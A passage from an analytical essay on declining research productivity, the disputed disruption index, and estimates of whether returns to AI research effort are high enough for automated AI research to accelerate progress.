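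| Breast cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | Fell 23-fold | – |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | Fell 25-fold | – |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | Fell 41-fold | 3.4 |

Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year, while spending on research to improve seeds rose much faster. Cotton is the one exception, and only when that spending includes research on pesticides and herbicides.

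For medicine, Bloom and colleagues divided the years of life saved by the number of published clinical trials. The figure for cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. The number of new drugs per unit of research also fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014.

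Research productivity at listed US companies fell by about 9 percent a year on average, when progress is measured by growth in sales, employment, market value or sales per worker. These are weak measures of ideas, since a company can also grow through advertising. Bloom and colleagues also left out decades in which a company shrank. When they put many of those companies back, productivity still fell about 8-fold over three decades, compared with 9-fold without them.

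Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that each technology might run into diminishing returns while new ones keep the overall supply of ideas steady. Bloom and colleagues tested this using the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

Research effort rose 23-fold, while the growth rate of total factor productivity fell by nearly half. If research productivity had been constant, that growth rate would also have risen 23-fold. New technologies evidently didn't bring enough easy ideas to keep research productivity steady. The whole-economy figures are rough, though, because the spending includes software, music, books and films, and total factor productivity can change for reasons unrelated to research, such as how well an economy allocates its workers.

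Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, even though β is far lower for chips, because companies expanded chip research so quickly. Dividing the growth rate of the technology by that of research effort gives an r of about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy. Research productivity can therefore fall whether r is above or below 1, so estimating r for AI requires data on AI itself.

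### What counts as progress, and who counts as a researcher

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. For chips, counting transistors added instead of percentage growth reverses the result, since each unit of research effort added over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971.

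Measuring progress in absolute terms instead of percentages makes less difference for the economy and corn. Total factor productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year, or roughly threefold over 70 years, so the absolute gain per researcher still fell about 14-fold. For corn, it fell more than 20-fold. Percentages are also the right scale for the feedback loop in AI research, where the workforce grows in proportion to software quality.

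Research has expanded so much that it may now employ less talented people. Bloom and colleagues try to adjust for this by dividing research spending by the average income of all male graduates to get S, the effective number of researchers. But as more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, which would hold down average income, inflate S and exaggerate the fall in research productivity. They got similar results using national output per person instead of graduates' income, but that doesn't measure research talent directly either.

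Overlapping work could explain some of the fall too. Bloom and colleagues assume λ is 1 in their main results and try 0.75 as a check. With a λ of 0.75, an 18-fold increase in chip research counts as only a 9-fold increase, which leaves a 9-fold fall in productivity that overlap doesn't explain. They argue that overlap matters less when a field grows gradually than when it doubles its workforce within a year.

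### The disruption index

Science as a whole has no equivalent of transistors per chip, so bibliometric researchers have looked for breakthroughs in citations. The disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith first developed for patents, is a score of the kind that Singh and colleagues used. It assumes that a breakthrough makes earlier work obsolete, so that later papers stop citing that work. A paper's score is

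(F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 30, B is 10 and R is 60, the score is 0.2. Scores run from −1 for work that consolidates earlier ideas to 1 for work that replaces them.

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported in *Nature* that average scores had fallen steeply since the mid-twentieth century. INSEAD, Park's business school, summarises the finding by saying that breakthroughs make up a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, so even on this account science hadn't run out of them.

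#### Missing references

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced the decline to papers that the databases listed without any references. For such a paper, B and R are always 0, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. A bug in plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers with this score from the original charts, though the averages included them. They made up only 4.3 percent of the papers, but they raised the average substantially because most scores are close to 0.

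Holst and colleagues then checked 100 papers and 100 patents that the databases listed without references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Such errors were more common in older records, which made older research look more disruptive. When they removed everything with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

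Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had checked records from a different database, SciSciNet. The database behind the 2023 result, Web of Science, contained 48 of the 100 papers and correctly listed references for 45 of them. Park and colleagues also found that a fifth of the critics' sample consisted of items that weren't research, including millions of editorials and obituaries. Using the critics' statistical model, they found that disruptiveness still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

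*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026. By then, the critics had changed their title to the weaker claim that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, still says that almost all of the decline disappears after correction, but adds that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. According to The Economist, the critics say they reconstructed the original analysis from Web of Science, but Funk says they did it improperly. Outsiders can't easily check who is right, because Web of Science isn't openly available.

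The two results are compatible because, with over 22 million papers, a decline can lose most of its size and still be statistically significant. The comparison with Nobel winners is also weaker than it sounds, since they score only 0.09 above average on a scale from −1 to 1. That small gap may reflect how poorly the index measures great work more than how much science has changed.

#### Longer reference lists

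Correct data would not remove a second problem. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by F + B gives

c / (1 + k), where c = (F − B)/(F + B) and k = R/(F + B)

*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) shows that k rises as papers cite more references, which pushes scores towards 0. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Across science, reference lists have grown by about 1.8 percent a year, or 3.2-fold over 65 years. If k started at 3, that growth would reduce a paper's score to about 37 percent of its former value, even if scientists' work were as original as before.

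Petersen and colleagues also compared ordinary articles in the journal *PNAS* with a longer online format that differed mainly in length, and found support for the same effect. After adjusting for this effect in 7.8 million articles, they found that disruptiveness rose very slightly between 2005 and 2015. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, object that these articles date from 1995 to 2015, after the steepest part of the reported decline.

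Adjusting for longer reference lists can also remove a real change. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) finds the evidence for citation inflation convincing, but warns that longer lists may be part of how research becomes less disruptive. If scientists cite more papers because their work depends more on earlier results, the adjustment would hide the change the index is supposed to detect.

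#### Whether the index measures breakthroughs

*Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (2023) points out that the yearly average disruption score gives every paper equal weight, so a paper with two citations and a score of −1 cancels out one with 1,000 citations and a score of 1. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

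Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reanalysed data from a study that found older scientists less disruptive. Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive countries, with around 56 percent of their papers scoring positive on the disruption index, compared with 27 percent for China. Larrègue and Gingras suspect that the index reflects local citation habits. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it doesn't class the paper on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as disruptive. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) tested several versions of the index and found that none met both of the paper's two standards.

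Wu and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the 2023 study, list 105 studies of changes in disruptiveness, most of which report a decline. Many use the same index or a similar one, so they may share its faults. Others do not use citations, including one that analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Studies of car models, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints also report declines, but early products have few predecessors to resemble, which could make them look disruptive in any field.

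AI research is one of the exceptions on the list. Its disruptiveness rose after 2014, although another study found that AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades. Given these problems, the disruption index adds little to the case that ideas are running out, but Bloom and colleagues' figures don't depend on it.

### The range of concepts in paper titles

*Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science*, Milojević's essay for the OECD, uses words instead of citations. The method extracts phrases such as "scanning tunnelling microscopy" from paper titles and counts the distinct ones in a sample of 10,000, which come from about 3,000 articles. Fixing the sample size matters because phrases repeat more often in a larger literature, even if it covers the same range of subjects.

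Between 1900 and 2020, the number of papers grew exponentially, but the range of concepts grew only linearly. It expanded fastest just after the Second World War and again after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its growth slowed from 2004 and stopped in some years.

The range of ideas kept expanding in physics, astronomy and biology, expanded more slowly in computer science, and stagnated in chemistry and engineering. In medicine, it has shrunk since about 2009. If ideas were running out across science, there is no obvious reason why physics, one of the oldest sciences, would keep expanding while engineering stagnated.

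The measure also can't distinguish a field that has stopped changing from one that keeps replacing its concepts, because the count could stay flat even if every phrase in the sample were new each year. China now publishes more papers than any other country, and they cover a narrower range than American, French or German ones, so its growing share could also hold down the total even if no country narrowed its research. Milojević adds that concentrating on fewer problems may solve them sooner but lead to fewer new ideas later.

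### Four explanations for the same decline

Research productivity would fall if researchers had used up the easy ideas, if they needed longer training, if those in crowded fields ignored new work, or if safe projects were better for their careers. A decline alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but they predict the largest declines in different places.

| Explanation | Where productivity should fall most | Source of the limit |
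|---|---|---|
| Easy ideas used up | Technologies that have already advanced furthest | The ideas that remain |
| Longer training | Fields with the most to learn | How fast people learn |
| Crowded attention | Fields that publish the most papers | How much people can read |
| Incentives for safe work | Institutions that penalise failure | How people fund and judge research |

#### Easy ideas used up

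Chips and crops provide the best evidence that ideas are running out. Both have clear targets, and companies profit from a better chip or seed whether or not anyone cites the research behind it. Crowded journals and academic careers therefore can't account for much of the decline. Larger teams and longer training still might, since chip research has become very specialised.

If this explanation is right, the limit would apply to any researcher with the same tools, as Thorstad argues. But new tools can make hard problems easy, which may be why the productivity of cancer research rose before it fell. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to scientists who declared their fields nearly finished shortly before a revolution, as some physicists did in the 1890s. Those mistakes give good reason to distrust predictions that a field is exhausted, but they don't explain why chip companies needed 18 times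 as much research to maintain the same pace.

#### Longer training

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones behind the idea production equation) argued that people now have to learn more before they can add anything new, an explanation he called the "burden of knowledge". Bloom and colleagues cite his 2009 finding that inventors were getting their first patent later in life than before and that research teams had grown.

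The years lost to longer training can't explain much by themselves. Someone who retires at 65 and starts research at 30 instead of 25 loses an eighth of a career. Most of that time doesn't enter Bloom and colleagues' figures, which count spending on research, not on education. A large effect would have to come from narrower expertise and the effort of coordinating specialists. The trends in age and team size could also have other causes, such as a shortage of permanent jobs or easier communication. How long a subject takes to learn depends on the people learning it as well as on how much there is to know.

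#### Crowded attention

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scientists' attention draws on a 2021 study by Johan Chu and James Evans. According to *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist, Chu and Evans analysed 90 million papers and found that new papers have more trouble becoming established as fields grow.

This evidence is about citations, and scientists may cite famous papers out of habit while using newer ones. Large fields also tend to be old, so they may have used up more of their easy ideas. Comparing fields of the same age but different sizes would help separate the effect of size from the effect of age. If attention is the cause, the good ideas exist and may already be published, but too few people have read them.

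#### Incentives for safe work

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues, who found that biomedical researchers concentrate too heavily on molecules already known to be important. Experiments on these molecules are more likely to produce a publishable paper, and researchers have come to favor them more over time. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the physicist Peter Higgs, who said he wouldn't be considered productive enough to get an academic job today.

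A change in the rules provides better evidence, because it can alter incentives without altering the ideas that remain. One study listed by Wu and colleagues found that the proportion of non-disruptive patents rose substantially after a change in US patent law in 2000. But leaving academia doesn't seem to make researchers less cautious. Another study on the list followed 143,000 AI researchers and found that those who moved to industry produced less novel and less disruptive work. Companies have their own reasons to prefer safe projects, and they may keep their most original results secret.

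### Combining old ideas

New ideas can also come from combining old ones, as the economist Martin Weitzman proposed in a 1998 model of growth. A thousand ideas form 499,500 pairs, and two thousand form 1,999,000, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The supply of possible inventions can grow much faster than the number of researchers, and progress depends on how many combinations they have the resources to test.

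Charles Jones later studied how good the best combination is likely to be. If quality follows an exponential distribution in which each additional point makes a combination about 2.7 times rarer, the best of N combinations has a quality of roughly ln N, which is 6.9 for a thousand combinations and 13.8 for a million. Researchers therefore have to square the number of combinations they test to double the quality of their best find.

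Researchers would do much better if they could test every combination. A set of n ingredients has 2^n possible combinations, so the best has a quality of about 0.69n, and exponential growth in ingredients would produce exponential growth in quality. But going from 20 ingredients to 40 raises the number of combinations from about a million to about a trillion. Researchers could only keep up if they could rule out most combinations without trying them.

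The evidence on whether scientists are finding new combinations is mixed. Petersen and colleagues cite one study that found a steady rate and another that found a persistent increase over about 30 years. Wu and colleagues list a study that found scientists now combine ideas from different fields less often. These studies measure whether a combination is new, and most new combinations may be useless.

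## Measured returns to research effort in AI

Whether AI progress would speed up after full automation depends on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Most central estimates for AI software are somewhat above 1, but they depend heavily on which improvements and researchers they include and how they account for the growth of compute.

### Comparing two growth rates

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In the idea production equation, software efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means that

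λ × (growth rate of E) = β × (growth rate of A)

Since r is λ/β, it equals the growth rate of software efficiency (A) divided by the growth rate of research effort (E). For example, if software efficiency doubles four times while research effort doubles three times, r is about 1.33.

This shortcut requires steady growth. If research effort has recently started growing faster, software progress may not have caught up yet, in which case the ratio will be lower than the true r. Steady growth also makes it impossible to estimate λ and β separately, because a λ of 1.4 with a β of 1 gives the same growth rate as a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5.

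Erdil and colleagues compare this shortcut with more demanding methods. One is Bayesian estimation, which starts from a range of plausible values for λ and β and gives more weight to those that reproduce the data. Computer chess is a favourable case because ratings show how programs improved over time, whereas most other software has only an average trend. They estimate r for chess at 0.83, and Tadepalli calculates a 95 percent interval of 0.53 to 1.12 from their standard error.

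They also warn that often no measure of research effort explains a technology's progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Since software doesn't improve without anyone working on it, this mostly shows how little we can learn about λ from the available data.

### Three subfields of AI

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error. They measured progress by how much less compute newer software needs to reach the same performance. They measured research effort by counting papers in each subfield, which approximates the number of researchers but gives more weight to productive ones. Chan and colleagues, who rely on the results, describe the effort measure as the number of unique authors. The two measures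 would give the same r only if papers and authors had grown at the same rate.

The central estimates of r for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, r is 1.89, with a 90 percent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Reinforcement learning has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extend below 1, so the data for these two subfields are compatible with progress that slows down after full automation.

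These intervals assume that the equation is correct and that papers are a good measure of effort. They also come from very little data. Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of software progress for each subfield, so they assumed that progress had been constant and chose starting values that typically produce exponential growth. They suspect that models trained to reason at length may have sped up software progress, which would mean it was not constant.

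They also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. With continuous compounding, the company's staff grew by 0.85 a year (about 2.3-fold) and its spending on compute by 1.3 (about 3.7-fold), while the efficiency of language model software grew by 1.1 (about threefold). Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of 0.67, their estimate of its share of research spending. In 2024, OpenAI budgeted $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which would make the share 0.59, and adjustments for equity and for staff outside research raise it to about 0.75. Research effort therefore grew by

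0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. If only staff counted as research effort, the same figures would give an r of 1.29. One company's record can thus fall on either side of 1, depending on whether compute counts as an input to research. Ho and Whitfill add that if experiments need compute and its supply stays fixed, their estimates should fall by about two-thirds, which would put all of them below 1.

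### Seventeen months to a tenfold faster pace

Chan and colleagues used the results for the three subfields to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Across the subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. With fixed compute, the growth rate of software efficiency (A) is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

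For the first doubling, they took 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. The next three doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, and the ninth takes about 16 days. All nine take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, software would be 512 times as efficient as at the start and improving more than ten times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

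Chan and colleagues present this as what would happen if r stayed the same and no other bottleneck emerged. Soon afterwards the equation gives an impossible result, with infinitely many doublings inside 19 months. From the third doubling on, software efficiency would also double in less time than a large training run takes today, which is three months or more. But the acceleration could come sooner, because their calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump in research effort when millions of automated researchers begin work.

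#### A λ above 1

If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers working in parallel makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that it would less than double the speed, because parallel researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic when they discuss earlier estimates. They blame the shortage of data and hope that r is more reliable than λ and β separately.

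That hope is reasonable if the cause is steady growth, which lets us estimate the ratio of λ to β but not the size of each. It is less reasonable if the cause is a missing input. Compute grew along with the number of researchers, so counting only researchers credits them with what compute contributed. At OpenAI's growth rates, counting only staff would make a true λ of 1 look like 1.35 (1.15/0.85) and make the estimate of r too high by the same factor.

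Even if the estimate of r is right, λ affects how quickly progress accelerates. This table holds r at about 1.39, the value in Chan and colleagues' calculation, and varies λ.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Doublings until progress is ten times faster | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 12 | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 89% | 20 | 37 months |

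With a λ of 0.6, reaching a tenfold faster pace takes about three years instead of 17 months. It also requires r to stay constant while software becomes roughly a million times more efficient, compared with fewer than 400 times in the original calculation. Treating 17 months as a forecast would therefore be a mistake, although three years would still be fast by the standards of any other technology.

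### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

All of these estimates treat software quality as one number. Tadepalli's model splits it into efficiency, which is the research output of a unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. In the model, people do the remaining tasks. Research needs every task, and more work on one only partly makes up for less work on another.

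A self-sustaining acceleration needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit how fast the research can go. Improving capability alone lets AI do more kinds of work, but the same compute has to cover all of it, so the automated workforce doesn't grow.

Human tasks limit research less in this model than under Amdahl's law. If AI does a share α of the tasks and has unlimited compute, research capacity rises to at most

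1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

times what people could achieve alone. Here σ measures how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation. With half of the tasks automated, the limit is about 6 times, and with 90 percent automated, it is about 370 times. Amdahl's law corresponds to a σ of 0 and would allow only 2 times and 10 times. Nobody has measured σ for AI research.

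Tadepalli turns the two conditions into ratios of growth rates, each of which must exceed 1:

efficiency returns = (growth of efficiency) / (growth of research labour)

capability returns = (rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research labour)

Research labour grows by 0.86 a year, the recent rate of staff growth at leading AI companies. Efficiency grows by 0.92 a year, and dividing this by the growth in labour gives efficiency returns of 1.07. The capability returns are 3.45.

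#### How fast the human share shrinks

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the human share from METR's time horizons. These horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to compute. He then looks at how long people took on 96 of METR's test tasks and how working hours are spread across short and long tasks. He concludes that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do.

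That 60 percent comes from only 15 tasks, the ones that took people longer than four hours. If every task longer than an hour is included, each doubling automates about 30 percent of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead would lower the returns to about 1.3. Either change alone leaves them above 1, but making both lowers them to about 0.5. Capability is probably improving fast enough on Tadepalli's definition, but this is less certain than a central estimate of 3.45 suggests.

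#### Why efficiency matters most

The growth rate of efficiency is a weighted average of four measurements. The last column of this table gives the efficiency returns implied by each measurement alone.

| What the measurement covers | Growth per year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
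| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language model improvements that work equally well at any scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The price of running models gets the most weight because it determines how many automated researchers a given stock of compute can support. It is also the least certain of the four, since it comes from a small number of open models between April 2024 and November 2025. The period for research labour is different and starts in late 2022.

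Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain quantities. The capability and efficiency conditions both held in 49 percent of them. The capability condition alone held in 37 percent, the efficiency condition alone in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. The efficiency returns have a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The interval for the capability returns is much wider, from 0.60 to 8.22.

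Efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty because its central estimate is so close to the threshold that even a small error can change the outcome, and because estimates of it differ by a factor of more than ten. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and knowing everything else would remove 24 percent.

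Tadepalli cautions that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges of values to span the published evidence. His model also leaves out compute for experiments, and if AI systems had better research judgement than any person, it would treat that only as greater efficiency. In the model, AI can come ever closer to taking over every task but never does. If it did, only the efficiency condition would remain, and 56 percent of the simulations meet it.

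An r barely above 1 would also make little practical difference. With an r of 1.07 and a λ of 1, software efficiency would have to double about 51 times before progress became ten times faster. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, that would take more than seven years. With an r of 1.39 and the same λ, it would take 12 doublings and less than two years. Progress accelerates whenever r is above 1 and slows when it is below, but r has to be far enough above 1 for the acceleration to be called an explosion.

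### Software gains that depended on growing compute

Every historical estimate of r comes from a period when AI companies were rapidly increasing their use of compute, with the compute used for notable AI models growing about fourfold a year. If some software improvements were valuable only because of that growth, they would contribute less once compute stopped growing, and r would be lower than these estimates.

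*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is often cited for the pace of software progress. Its standard estimate assumes that each improvement saves the same proportion of compute at any scale, because letting the savings vary with scale made little difference to the statistical fit. Under that assumption, language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

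Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the improvements behind this figure. They removed newer components from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed without them. Most components saved less than half of the compute. Together with the switch from LSTMs, the networks that language researchers used before the Transformer, the improvements made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even with other improvements from the literature, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scales.

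Larger amounts of compute explain most of the difference. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. At the scale of models in 2017, the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Switching to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and better balancing model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, those two changes make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

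Their largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the extrapolation is long. But their experiments control which components a model uses, and a statistical comparison of published models can't do that. They also cite work by Parker Whitfill suggesting that the 22,000-fold figure is about ten times too high, because compute and measured efficiency rose together. A 2,200-fold gain would lower the growth rate of efficiency by 23 percent and reduce an r of 1.89 to about 1.5.

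Tadepalli's lowest measurement of efficiency comes from removing both of the large improvements completely, which leaves a 2.6-fold gain in 11 years, or 0.09 a year. This overcorrects, because researchers whose compute had stopped growing in 2017 would still have gained a great deal from inventing the Transformer. They would have missed only the further gains from using it at larger scales. Without this measurement, Tadepalli's efficiency returns would be 1.26 instead of 1.07.

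Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which scale matters more. If C is AI capability and T is the compute used for training, their equation is

C = min(A, T) × T

In this case, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, further software improvements have no effect without more compute, so even a huge automated workforce would soon stop making progress on fixed hardware.

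They also offer a different interpretation of the evidence. Researchers may have found improvements that work best at large scales because they expected compute to keep growing and looked for that kind. With fixed hardware, they would look for improvements that suit it. This is plausible, but nobody has observed how many improvements a leading AI company would find with fixed hardware. Josephson adds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scales also take the most compute to discover and test.

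### Missing progress and miscounted researchers

Other errors make r look too low. Most estimates measure progress in pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. They leave out post-training and better software for using tools, although many researchers work on these. If an estimate counts these researchers but not their results, it understates how productive each researcher is.

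Pre-training efficiency is also an awkward measure for the feedback loop, because more efficient training lets a developer build a more capable model, not run more copies of an existing one. Chan and colleagues suspect that these gains in capability are worth more than the equation implies, which would raise r. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence could lower r.

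Deciding which researchers to count creates an even larger uncertainty. A narrow group, such as the staff of a few leading companies, grows faster than the whole field because it started small. For the same amount of progress, faster growth in research effort gives a lower estimate of r. This table applies Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth, 0.92 a year, to three measures of effort that he lists.

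| Who or what counts as research effort | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute, weighted by spending | 1.15 | 0.80 |

There are good arguments for a broad measure of research effort. Language models use residual connections, which link layers in a neural network and came from computer vision, and OpenAI builds on academic research. But many papers in other subfields have nothing to do with language models, and ideas from outside the leading companies may not work at the scale of their models. Ho and Whitfill don't know how to adjust for this, but they think including academia would probably raise r.

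For automated research, whose effort to count depends on whom the AI systems replace. If they replace only a company's own staff, the supply of ideas from universities and competitors won't grow with the company's compute. An r estimated from the company's staff alone would include the effect of those outside ideas, so the company couldn't rely on the same returns once its own workforce outgrew everyone else's.

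The idea production equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill note that, according to the equation, an unlimited number of researchers as good as Alec Radford would make unlimited progress in five minutes. In reality, they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others. An r that is accurate for today's workforce could therefore be too high for one a thousand times larger, and economists have mostly tested the equation on inputs that grow by a few percent a year. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an equation that includes a limit, but Ho and Whitfill think it would be harder to estimate.

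### Comparison with chips, crops and chess

Bloom and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison with other technologies. The figures are calculated with λ set to 1, so r is 1 divided by their β.

| Technology | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 5 | – |
| Language models, by number of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, by number of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Efficiency of AI software, by company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
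| Language models, by OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | – |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| US economy | 0.3 | – |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 0.22 | – |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 0.14 | – |

The intervals for language models and computer vision by number of papers are 90 percent intervals, and the others are 95 percent intervals. Bloom and colleagues count spending on equipment as research effort. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that r would be lower for these technologies if only the number of researchers grew, as would happen in a feedback loop with fixed compute.

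Even so, r for chips stayed well above 1 for more than 40 years. Returns to chip research were therefore high enough for explosive progress, and only an automated workforce was missing. For corn and the wider economy, r is far below 1. Diminishing returns alone would rule out acceleration in AI only if its r were much closer to theirs than current estimates suggest.

Computer chess is the closest comparison, since it is also software and has better data. Its estimated return to research effort is 0.83, which should lower confidence in the higher figures for AI. But AI may have more improvements left to find, because chess programs play only one game, while AI researchers can work on training data, network designs and many other things.

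The AI estimates also share much of their evidence. Tadepalli uses the same studies of language models and image classifiers that other researchers have used to measure software progress, along with staff figures that Ho and Whitfill reported. Several central estimates are just above 1, but they don't independently confirm one another. Together, the estimates make an r above 1 plausible, perhaps slightly more likely than not before accounting for compute, but they are too uncertain to support a date.

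### Measuring the feedback directly

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a number to describe how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research. The number compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how quickly that research gets harder. When it is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they fade. Hiring more people or buying more compute can speed up progress without changing this number, so faster progress wouldn't settle whether automated research would level off. The number can also rise above 1 before any acceleration is visible, because an improvement has to pass through a whole development cycle before it helps with the next one.

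Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead of more analysis of old data. A company could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and see how many improvements each group finds. Researchers could also measure how often improvements that work in small models carry over to large ones, and how much past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that this would add much to what machine learning researchers already study, and suggested looking at what prevents AI from automating real research tasks.

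The random budgets would address the largest gap in the evidence, because historical data can't separate the effect of researchers from the effect of the compute they used. But testing improvements at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring those companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Those reports would at least replace the guesses about OpenAI's budget with real figures.

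## Which limits automation would remove

Every estimate of r comes from years when people did nearly all of the research. AI systems doing research would escape some of the limits those people faced, so the returns to their work could be different. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones extend the usual analogy for β, which compares finding ideas to fishing in a pond. AI may solve a problem with the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond."

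This table covers the limits other than the pond, starting with those that depend on the fishermen.

| Limit | How it slows human research | With AI researchers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Fields can't hire as fast as problems get harder | Goes away, but compute takes its place | Estimates of the automated workforce |
| Years of training | People take decades to become researchers | Goes away once one model has the skills | How software works |
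| Narrow specialisation | Each person masters a shrinking part of the subject | Probably shrinks | Indirect |
| Capacity to read | Good work goes unnoticed | Shrinks, but copies have to coordinate | Mostly reasoning |
| Career incentives | Researchers prefer safe projects | Goes away, but bad training goals can do similar harm | Behaviour of current systems |
| Compute for experiments | Equipment is scarce and expensive | Remains, perhaps decisively | Two conflicting estimates |
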